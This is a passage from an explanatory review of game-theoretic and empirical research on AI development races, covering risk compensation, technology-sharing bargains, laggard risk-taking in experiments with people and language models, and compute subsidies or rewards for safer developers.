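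As in the Armstrong race, recklessness comes from a contestant's position, not its character. A funder who puts a safety-focused AI developer in front also puts its rivals behind. A rival that is far behind or doesn't greatly mind losing will probably stay cautious, but a capable one that strongly minds losing may release a system early. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among people who were behind. In the real world, though, a laggard that can catch up by buying more compute may be less likely to gamble.

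### When safer technology raises total risk

The same choice between versions means safety research can backfire. If the powerful version becomes safer, states may use it when they would otherwise have used the weaker version or waited, an effect economists call risk compensation.

One of the draft's examples has e = 0.3, δ1 = 0.05, σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05 and α = 0.25, with one state ahead. If full deployment has a 25% chance of causing a disaster, the states deploy only if they tie, and then they use the weaker version. Solving the model gives a total risk of 3.7%. If researchers lower that chance of disaster to 16%, both states deploy fully at every stage, and total risk rises to 17%. Further improvements then reduce total risk, but even if full deployment caused a disaster only 6% of the time, total risk would be 6.4%, still above the original 3.7%.

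Improving the weaker version has the opposite effect. If the danger of full deployment stays at 25% and researchers cut the danger of partial deployment from 5% to 1%, total risk falls from 3.7% to 1.6%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore suggests that researchers might sometimes work on the safety of less powerful technology, or delay sharing a small advance until they can make the powerful version much safer. The case for delay is weaker when developers are bitter rivals, because they may already be using their most powerful technology, in which case any improvement in its safety lowers total risk.

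The large jump in the example occurs partly because states have only two versions to choose from. With a continuous range, they could respond to a small safety improvement by taking only slightly more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model, by a team that includes Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which developers trade safety against performance along a curve. Rivals can cancel the whole benefit of a small safety advance by building more capable systems. A large enough advance makes the race safer, because developers eventually find it too costly to increase performance further. Modeling Cooperation considers it very unlikely in practice that a safety advance would raise total risk.

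Models with other structures give similar results. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race perpetually when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. *AI Safety* (2024) compares some safety measures to chalk that lets a climber get high enough for a fall to kill her. This argument assumes that the measure only delays the first failure until the system is more powerful and the failure does more harm, but it doesn't require anyone to become reckless.

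Economists have looked for risk compensation among drivers since Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules led people to drive more "intensely", as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. Motor racing is a closer parallel to an AI race because the drivers also compete with one another. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found strong evidence that a rule requiring head and neck restraints in NASCAR, the American stock car series, led to more accidents and greater danger for spectators and pit crews. The rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

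These studies show that competitors respond to safety improvements, but not that the response usually cancels the benefit. In NASCAR, drivers were much safer, but some of the added danger fell on people outside the cars. AI developers could respond the same way if a safety advance protected their own business more than the public.

### Sharing technology with a laggard that stops racing

A leader can also help a laggard on the condition that the laggard leaves the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, where two states accumulate basic AI knowledge. The first state to reach an unknown threshold develops "transformative AI", which benefits it and harms its rival from then on. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs money and can cause accidents that hurt both.

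Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes. The gap stays constant, so the bargain helps the laggard without leveling the contest. If either side breaks the agreement, both return to what they would have done without it, which may mean racing until one of them wins. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. There are also fewer accidents, because only one state experiments and the laggard uses only what the leader has already tested.

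Whether both sides accept a deal depends on how far behind the laggard is. If basic advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop racing, with or without a deal. If they are worth more, it may keep doing research even with almost no chance of winning. A deal may then be possible only in a middle range of gaps, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one behind prefers to race, while a leader that is three or more ahead doesn't feel threatened enough to share.

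Higher stakes can make such a deal easier, because they give the leader more reason to prevent a race. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing in this example to a quarter, the leader refuses to share, whatever the size of the gap.

Paying the laggard to stop racing may not work. The laggard can take a one-off payment and keep racing. Regular payments let the leader pull further ahead until the laggard is no longer a threat, and then the leader can stop paying. A laggard that expects this won't agree to the deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, although in some cases only payments work.

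Neither kind of cheating necessarily makes a deal impossible. Even if the leader can't detect secret research, the laggard may prefer free technology to research that costs money and could cause an accident that exposes it. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one on a fixed schedule. This arrangement is fragile, because a leader that has been unlucky may have nothing to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

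The historical model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected, including several that could soon have built a bomb, and the final text of 1968 promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

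It is hard to know how much of this restraint the bargain explains. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that military alliances also played a part, and they cite studies finding that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely. The danger of strengthening the recipient could be greater in AI if the shared technology also helps it build more advanced systems.

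The bargain restrains only the laggard, so it does little about a careless leader. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities while preserving access to current, safe applications. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a total ban on some research may be better for humanity when the technology is dangerous enough.

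Stafford and Trager also raise the possibility of using help as a threat, though they leave it for others to model. An altruistic funder could promise to support the safest competitor if others race unsafely. If everyone believed the promise, it might deter unsafe racing without the funder spending anything. The frustrated laggard is a problem for this idea because, if deterrence failed and the funder had to pay, its money could leave a capable, hostile rival behind the competitor it supported, with a stronger reason to gamble.

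## Whether people and AI models take more risks when behind

In the Stafford race, a capable laggard cuts corners because a small chance of winning is better than none. This idea predates the AI race models, and researchers have looked for evidence of it among weightlifters, fund managers, paid volunteers and, in 2026, language models. The results partly support it. Contestants slightly behind often take more risks than the leader, but those far behind often don't. In the AI race experiment, people responded more clearly to a reckless rival than to their own position.

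### Why luck helps the laggard

Suppose that two developers each release a model and the better one wins. The leader's model is better by 1 unit on average, but each result also depends on luck, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. For a lead of L and standard deviations of s1 and s2,

laggard's chance of winning = Φ(−L/√(s1² + s2²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The laggard wins 24% of the time. If it switches to an approach with the same average result but a standard deviation of 3, it wins 38% of the time. The new approach makes its worst results worse, but the laggard would usually have lost in those cases anyway.

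The leader wants luck to play a small role. If it could remove all luck from its own results, it would win 84% of the time instead of 76%. But once the laggard has switched to the riskier approach, doing so would raise the leader's chance of winning only from 62% to 63%.

How much the laggard gains by gambling depends on how far behind it is:

| Lead | Laggard wins, standard deviation 1 | Laggard wins, standard deviation 3 | Gain in percentage points |
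|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 24% | 38% | 14 |
| 2 | 8% | 26% | 18 |
| 3 | 2% | 17% | 15 |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 6% | 6 |

Extra variance has no value at a tie and the most value when the laggard is about 2 units behind. Its value falls beyond that because even a wild gamble seldom closes a huge gap. Suppose gambling has a downside that the laggard accepts only for a gain of at least 16 points. The laggard then gambles when it is 2 units behind, but not when it is 1 or 3 behind. A funder would therefore trigger the gamble by moving the laggard from 3 units behind to 2, and stop it by moving the laggard from 2 to 1.

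The same reasoning can hold in longer races. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one in a race with no final period. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* also finds that the follower is more likely to take the riskier path to an innovation. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, let contestants adjust their risk at every moment. An earlier version, *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, finds that patient contestants play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under one condition, however, both contestants take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them quickly becomes dominant.

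### What the gamble costs

A laggard may accept an approach that is worse on average for more variance. In the example with a lead of 1, it would choose the approach with a standard deviation of 3 even if that left it up to 1.2 units further behind on average. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) finds a similar sacrifice when firms choose a line of research. If the laggard copies the leader, good luck tends to help both and the gap stays about the same. So the laggard picks a different and less promising path, and the leader tends to pull further ahead.

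Gambling can also reduce effort. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide 2002) models a tournament in which contestants choose both how hard to work and how widely their results vary. In equilibrium they take excessive risks and make little effort. They work less because effort improves their chance of winning less when results vary more. For example, if two equal developers both raise their standard deviation from 1 to 3, a little extra effort adds only a third as much to either one's chance of winning.

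When one developer is ahead, the effect of gambling on the value of extra effort depends on the size of the lead. If only the laggard gambles and the lead is 1, extra effort becomes about 45% less valuable to both developers. If the lead is 3, it becomes nearly three times as valuable, because the gamble makes a hopeless contest competitive.

Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, point out that Hvide restricts the kinds of risk contestants can take. They let contestants in an all-pay auction add any luck that leaves their average result unchanged and never makes a result negative. With two equal contestants, a prize worth 1 and a cost of x² for effort x, average effort in the model is 0.5 each, compared with 0.67 when they can't gamble. Rent dissipation, the total cost of effort as a share of the prize, falls from 100% to 50%. More gambling can therefore reduce both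 the effort in a race and the share of the prize wasted on it.

Whether total risk rises depends on the kind of gamble. An AI developer that tries an unusual design increases the variance of its own results, but this may be harmless to everyone else. Skipping safety tests can harm others, though it may not increase the variance of the developer's results if it reliably saves three months.

### Weightlifters and fund managers

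In weightlifting, researchers can observe risk separately from performance, because lifters announce a weight before they attempt it and only successful lifts count. Announcing a heavier weight is therefore a bigger gamble. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. It compares each athlete's choices at different stages of the same competition, which removes most differences in ability.

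Risk-taking rose from first place to sixth and then fell. In Genakos and Pagliero's preferred estimates, athletes in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, half the usual increase between attempts. A simpler method gave about 0.9 kg. Below 17th place, athletes took no more risk than the leader. The researchers attribute the decline to the shrinking chance of catching up. This also explains why the gain from gambling falls at large leads in the example above.

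The biggest increases in risk between neighboring places came between first and second and between third and fourth, where the medals stop. Lifters seem to have responded to the prizes they could gain by moving up, not just to being behind.

The leaders' caution didn't make them perform better. At any given weight, an athlete was at least 10% more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero suspect that leaders perform worse under pressure.

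Leaders sometimes take more risks too. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) found that bench-press competitors attempted heavier weights under pressure from rivals below them as well as above. Those trying to overtake a rival succeeded less often, while those defending their place succeeded slightly more often. These were amateur events without prize money, so they may be a poor guide to companies. But if AI developers behave the same way, helping a laggard catch up could make both sides take more risks.

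Fund managers have much more money at stake. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new investment tends to flow to the fund with the best performance in a calendar year, so a manager who is behind at midyear has a reason to gamble. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) examined 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that managers who were losing at midyear tended to increase their funds' volatility more than those who were winning.

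Later researchers got mixed results, and in some periods the winning funds increased their risk more than the losing funds did. Part of the original pattern may also be a statistical illusion. Funds with unusually low risk in the first half of a year tend to earn less, and their risk then rises back to normal. This can look as if trailing managers chose to take more risk even when they didn't. Some theorists argue that the leading manager should take more risk than the trailing one, at least when neither can bet on falling prices.

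*Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* tested the theory on professional teams and found no support for the prediction that those behind take more risks in the final stage, which suggests that being behind doesn't increase risk-taking in every competition.

### An AI race between paid volunteers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the idea more directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026. Their main analysis covers 338 people, who played online in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more that round, whatever the rival did.

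The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

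These rules reward taking a small risk. In a nine-round race between two companies that always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one company chooses Unsafe once and the other keeps choosing Safe, the first company wins outright. Even with the maximum risk set at 90%, its risk of a setback is only 10%, and its expected earnings rise to about 99 points.

Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time after the first round. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, which they measured by offering a choice of gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe choices, but those attitudes didn't.

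The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, compared with 56% in the other two groups. But the difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for participants' backgrounds. The mix of participants also differed, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group.

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what else might explain the choices. The table gives coefficients from five regressions, and a positive coefficient means that Unsafe became more likely.

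| Regression | Rival's last choice was Unsafe | Each extra step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Without interactions | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (not significant) |
| Same, plus own first choice | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| With interactions | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| Same, plus own first choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered mixed model | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

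A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, and a coefficient of −0.296 reduces them by about a quarter. The interaction terms let the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round. In the last three rows, the position coefficient applies only when both had just chosen Safe.

The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. People who were behind were significantly more likely to choose Unsafe in only one of the five regressions, and only after both players had chosen Safe. In that same regression, when a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the coefficient on position was about +0.17, so being ahead was associated with choosing Unsafe more. This may be partly because choosing Unsafe moves a player forward, so people who tend to choose it are often ahead.

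The response to the rival's last choice is better supported. It is significant in the first four regressions and falls just short of significance in the fifth, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Part of what looks like copying in the first four may therefore reflect differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that all of these results are associations that may not be causal.

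If real developers copy their rivals in this way, how a funded developer spends its money could matter more than how far it catches up. A laggard that closes the gap by cutting corners gives the leader a reckless example to follow, which the leader would not have if the laggard kept its precautions.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same game, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's three models (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) ranged from 73% to 83%.

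Each model also behaved much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, and 95% of those by GPT-5-nano fell into three.

Some models responded to the size of the private risk far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum private risk was 10%, but only 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always choosing Unsafe at the lowest risk to almost never choosing it at the highest. GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed with the level of risk.

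Position had no consistent effect. It was the best predictor of GPT-5-nano's choices but did not predict Claude Opus 5's. The Claude Opus 5 result is weak evidence of how that model would behave if it fell behind, because two copies that make the same choices stay level.

Races with three to five players produced more variation in rank. Pham and colleagues report results by rank for the two OpenAI models, including some runs in which the instructions described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks:

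| Model and instructions | Unsafe when leading | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Without a description of an executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as the theory predicts. When the description was of a risk-seeking executive, the pattern reversed, probably because frequent Unsafe choices had put those companies ahead. Rank made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-nano. For both models, the description mattered far more than rank. Across the five models that Pham and colleagues tested with the full range of descriptions, moving from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

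It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison, some of which are much more capable. Even a model that understands the game may react more to the words "safe" and "unsafe" than to the payoffs. For now, these results are better evidence about how a model's instructions shape its choices than about how an AI company would respond to losing its lead.

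### A private setback is not a shared disaster

The setback in these games wipes out one company's earnings but not its rival's. Likewise, only the lifter loses out when a lift fails. (Fund managers are a partial exception, because their clients lose money too.) In the Stafford race, however, a gamble by a developer that is behind can cause a disaster for everyone.

The game also protects a company that finishes behind, which can't suffer a setback however often it chose Unsafe and keeps the extra 1.4 points from each Unsafe round. A participant with no hope of catching up can therefore choose Unsafe for a guaranteed profit. This makes it hard to tell whether participants who are behind choose Unsafe as a gamble to catch up or just to collect the extra points. They might behave quite differently if a setback could also wipe out their own earnings.

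A shared danger could increase or reduce risk-taking. Some people would probably take more care if their choices could ruin someone else. But caution would also protect them less, since a reckless rival could wipe out their earnings whatever they did.

The experiments also cannot measure enmity. A player who lets the rival win loses the prize but never has to choose between that loss and a disaster for both, which is the choice that decides whether the laggard gambles in the Stafford race. A version of the game in which a setback at either company, whether ahead or behind, wiped out both companies' earnings would come much closer to testing that prediction.

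## Subsidizing one developer's compute: the Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model

Developers in the Armstrong and Stafford races get their capability for free, but in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's 2023 paper they have to buy compute, so a funder can subsidize one developer's purchases. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large subsidy to one developer makes the race safer, but a modest one can easily raise total risk, even if it goes to the more careful developer.

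### Dividing compute between performance and safety

A developer that uses Xp units of compute for performance and Xs units for safety gets

p = B·Xp^β  and  s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

where p is its performance and s its safety. B and A measure how productive its compute is at each task, and β and α measure how quickly extra compute pays off. The safety-performance trade-off is θ. When θ is positive, a better system is harder to make safe. When θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier.

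As in the lottery, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its safety s is the odds that it causes no disaster, so its probability of causing none is s/(1 + s), or 90% when s = 9. In the paper's base case, every developer can cause a disaster, so two developers with s = 9 avoid one 81% of the time. If only the winner can cause a disaster, they avoid one 90% of the time.

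The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer loses d. Each developer also pays for the compute it uses.

Developers in this model spend too little on safety even by their own standards, because each one's precautions protect all of them while its performance helps only itself. Jensen's blog post *Safety and performance with competing managers* gives an example with two developers that each earn 1 if both play safe. A risky action triples a developer's payoff but has a 50% chance of wiping out both. If only one takes the risk, it expects 1.5 and its rival 0.5, so both take it and each expects only 0.75.

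The equations have no general solution, so Jensen and colleagues solve them by computer. The examples below use α = β = 0.5, A = 10, B = 1, d = 0.5 and a full price of 1 per unit of compute. Every developer can cause a disaster unless otherwise noted.

### Cheaper compute for everyone

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, that factor is 1.19 when θ = 0.5 and 0.84 when θ = 1.5. Safety falls in the second case because the more capable system adds more danger than the extra safety work offsets.

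A price cut leads identical developers to buy more of both, so its effect on risk depends on the same comparison. Jensen and colleagues find that dearer compute makes identical developers safer if and only if θ > α/β. In the example, the dividing line is θ = 1:

| θ | Total risk at full price | Total risk at half price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 28.1% |
| 1 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| 1.5 | 13.2% | 14.3% |

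(Only the change within each row matters, because the differences between rows depend on the units of performance.)

A tax on all compute therefore improves safety only if safety gets harder quickly enough as systems improve. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved similarly with model size. That is mildly encouraging, but a chatbot's harmlessness may be a poor guide to how hard it is to control a much more capable system.

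### Small and overwhelming subsidies

Now suppose that a funder discounts compute for only one of two identical developers, and θ = 1.5.

| Price the recipient pays | Its chance of winning | Total risk | Cost to the funder, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 50% | 13.2% | 0% |
| Half | 57% | 13.6% | 9% |
| A tenth | 72% | 13.2% | 63% |
| A hundredth | 85% | 10.7% | about 415% |

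At half price, the recipient buys nearly 80% more compute for performance and more than twice as much for safety. It still becomes slightly more dangerous, because its better system is harder to make safe. Its rival spends about as much on performance as before but cuts safety spending by roughly 5%, since it is now less likely to win the prize that a disaster would destroy.

Paying 90% of the recipient's bill only brings risk back to its starting level. Larger subsidies reduce risk further, and Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring risk as close to zero as the funder likes. The recipient can then win easily and still afford a great deal of safety. Its rival has almost no chance of winning but would still suffer in a disaster, so it has little reason to build anything dangerous.

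This last step requires d > 0, because a developer with no hope of winning and nothing to lose would have no reason to pay for safety. The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. If developers want more advanced AI for its own sake, a dominant one may use its cheap compute to go faster.

In the example, the subsidy that cuts risk by 2.5 percentage points costs about four times what the winner would gain. The exact figure depends on the invented parameters, but few funders could afford a subsidy anywhere near that size for a leading AI developer. Jensen acknowledges in a summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that the result isn't much use to a funder without enormous resources. Jensen adds that a small advantage for one developer can be especially bad, because laggards may trade safety for performance to catch up.

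### Help for the more productive developer

When a funder can afford only a modest subsidy, it matters who gets it. Suppose that the leader is twice as productive as the laggard (B = 2 instead of 1) and θ = 1, so that a discount for everyone would barely matter. Solving the model gives:

| Who pays half price | Leader's chance of winning | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, or both | 61% | 22.7% |
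| Leader | 68% | 21.8% |
| Laggard | 54% | 23.3% |

Subsidizing the leader eases some of the competitive pressure on it, so it spends relatively more on safety. Subsidizing the laggard brings the two closer together, and the leader cuts back on safety by more than the laggard improves. Both results agree with the Armstrong race, though the effects are much smaller in this model.

When the trade-off is stronger, subsidizing the leader is still better than subsidizing the laggard, but subsidizing neither is best. A subsidy to the leader widens its lead, but the harm from the extra compute outweighs that benefit.

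When θ is low, helping the laggard can be better than helping the leader. Neither developer has to give up much safety for performance, so a close race does little harm. Helping the leader mainly pushes the laggard further behind, and the laggard responds by taking less care over safety. But if only the winner can cause a disaster, Jensen and colleagues find that helping the leader is better whenever θ > −1, that is, unless better performance makes safety much easier.

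### A rival that thinks safety is easy

Funders usually choose a developer because it is careful, and the model's results depend heavily on how "careful" is defined. In the main part of the paper, the careful developer believes that A is low, while its rival believes that A is higher and that a little safety work reduces risk a lot.

In the next example, the careful developer has the correct belief, θ = 1, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The columns show total risk when the rival thinks safety is 2 or 100 times as easy as it really is.

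| Who pays half price | Rival thinks safety is 2 times as easy | Rival thinks safety is 100 times as easy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.5% | 27.7% |
| Careful developer | 13.2% | 25.6% |
| Rival | 13.4% | 29.2% |

Helping the careful developer is clearly right when its rival is wildly overconfident. Such a rival has a roughly 40% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, so any subsidy that makes the rival less likely to win is valuable. If the rival is only mildly overconfident, it hardly matters which developer the funder helps.

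Jensen and colleagues find that helping the careful developer is always better if the difference in beliefs is large enough. For moderate differences and some values of θ, helping the rival is better. The claim that helping the careful developer is better also fails when every developer can cause a disaster, because a careless rival remains dangerous after it loses.

A funder would therefore need to know whether a rival is reckless or only somewhat less worried, which is hard to judge from outside. Developers with different views of the danger might also agree about how much compute is needed for safety.

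### A developer that fears disaster more

An appendix to the paper defines carefulness differently. Both developers now know how hard safety is, but the careful one has a higher d, meaning that it would lose more in a disaster. Many people would find this definition more natural. Under it, a funder does better to subsidize the less careful developer in many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues examine.

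Suppose the careful developer has d = 1, its rival has d = 0.5, θ = 1, and both can cause a disaster.

| Who pays half price | Chance that the careful developer causes a disaster | Chance that its rival does | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.8% | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| Careful developer | 8.5% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Rival | 8.8% | 9.9% | 17.9% |

Subsidizing the careful developer makes it safer, but its rival falls behind and becomes more dangerous by about as much. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it doesn't have to compete as hard and takes more care. The careful developer is now behind, but it barely lowers its precautions because it has so much to lose.

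Helping the careful developer can still be better when θ is high, particularly if safety work is productive, performance work isn't, or compute is expensive. Jensen's earlier post *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* also varies which developer is better at producing performance. If the careful one is better, there is a middle range of θ in which it should pay less for compute than its rival, though this range shrinks as the careful developer's fear of disaster grows. If the careful one is worse, charging it more than its rival was safer in every case the post reports.

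Jensen suspects that the result depends on losers being able to cause disasters, which they can't do in the Armstrong race. A developer in this model always buys some performance, so a rival that falls behind may take more risk instead of giving up as the funder hoped.

These developers all care about safety only because they would lose the prize, and perhaps d as well, in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues note that their argument doesn't apply to a developer that cares purely about safety. A nonprofit that would give up the race rather than release a dangerous system might come close, and the model is little help in deciding whether to fund it.

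### How far to trust the results

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically rather than proving them. For each claim, they chose a range of plausible parameter values, solved the model at each point and checked that the claim held. The claims could fail at values they didn't try. But the main mechanisms are easy to follow, so the general pattern is more credible than any exact threshold.

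The number of developers in the model is also fixed, so a subsidy can't attract a new entrant or drive anyone out of business. The developers all know one another's costs and beliefs, and each chooses only once. Compute is the only input, so a developer can't respond by hiring more researchers. These assumptions probably matter most for large subsidies, because a dominant developer could lose its staff to new competitors over several years.

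The advice could change if the model let developers move more than once. Jensen's code repository *ai dynamic game* extends the model to several periods, in some of which nobody may win, but it contains no findings. In one pattern of behavior in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower always races, while the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. A subsidy that sped up the follower could therefore shorten the pause, an effect that no model with only one move per developer can capture.

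### Paying for safety instead of compute

In the model, a discount on all compute is poorly targeted because the recipient can use it for performance. With two identical developers and θ = 1, halving the price of one developer's safety compute lowers total risk from 19.9% to 18.4%. Halving the price of all that developer's compute lowers risk only to 19.7% and costs the funder more than twice as much. The narrower discount works better because it makes safety cheaper relative to performance and hardly changes the odds of winning, so the rival has little reason to spend less on safety.

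To discount compute only for safety research, the funder has to be able to distinguish it from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that this is much harder for regulators than measuring compute, and that real safety research can also advance capability. If a developer can relabel ordinary research as safety work, the discount will apply to its compute in general.

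Extra safety compute can substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe even without slowing development. Gan models a single developer that moves compute from customers to safety research without changing how much goes to capability research. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the most dangerous period. If the developer does most of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less pessimistic scenario. A grant for extra safety compute would also leave the pace of capability research unchanged.

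But a grant for safety compute may not make up for a very fast race. In an illustrative scenario from Gan's companion model, requiring all developers to spend 25% of their compute on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Slowing the race with a common limit on compute for capability research instead lowers it to 4%.

Another option is to give the discount only to developers that pass a safety audit, which Jensen's summary says would probably be much better than simply changing prices. This gives the recipient a reason to be careful, and if the offer is open to everyone, a rival can earn the same discount by improving its safety rather than by racing. But the audit has to measure something that matters for safety, or developers will spend their compute on passing it.

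*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar case for conditions. It calls the allocation of compute a "blunt tool" because a government has to know in advance which developers will use it well. Cloud providers could instead require audit results before a developer can use large amounts of compute. Regulators should set the conditions, since a cloud provider earns more by approving more customers.

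Developers may also need to be paid for safety even when they aren't racing. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because the businesses and their customers get part of the benefit. A minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy considers only lesser harms, such as toxic or misleading answers, so the paper is weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

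### Rewarding safe conduct

Other research examines whether rewards can make safe behavior spread. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best. The rules resemble those of the race between paid volunteers. Unsafe developers move v times as fast as safe ones, but an unsafe winner has probability R of losing everything it has earned.

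When the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends on R:

- If R is above 1 − 1/(3v), developers learn to be safe without any help.
- If R is below 1 − 1/v, unsafe development spreads, and the developers earn more on average than if all of them were safe.
- Between these values, they would all be better off safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.

If unsafe developers are 50% faster, this middle range runs from 33% to 78%. In the model, intervention is warranted only in this range.

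Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add developers that reward safe rivals by speeding them up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. The reward adds g to the rival's speed and costs the giver k of its own. Developers that play safe and give rewards can then hold their own against unsafe ones if

R > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3v)

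With v = 1.5, a reward of g = 1 at a cost of k = 0.5 lowers the threshold from 78% to 67%. A reward of 3 at a cost of 1.5 lowers it to 44%, but that reward is twice an unsafe developer's speed. As with compute subsidies, a small reward only partly solves the problem. Unlike a subsidy to a chosen developer, the reward goes to any developer that behaves safely, so a careless rival can get it by changing its behavior.

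Developers that give rewards stay rare in the model, because developers that accept rewards without giving any do better. An outside funder wouldn't have this problem, since it isn't trying to win the race.

When risk is in the middle range, slowing down unsafe developers usually works better than rewarding safe ones, unless the reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient by much more. However, strong punishment can suppress fast development where the risk is low and developers would gain from speed. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and punishment when it is clearly high.

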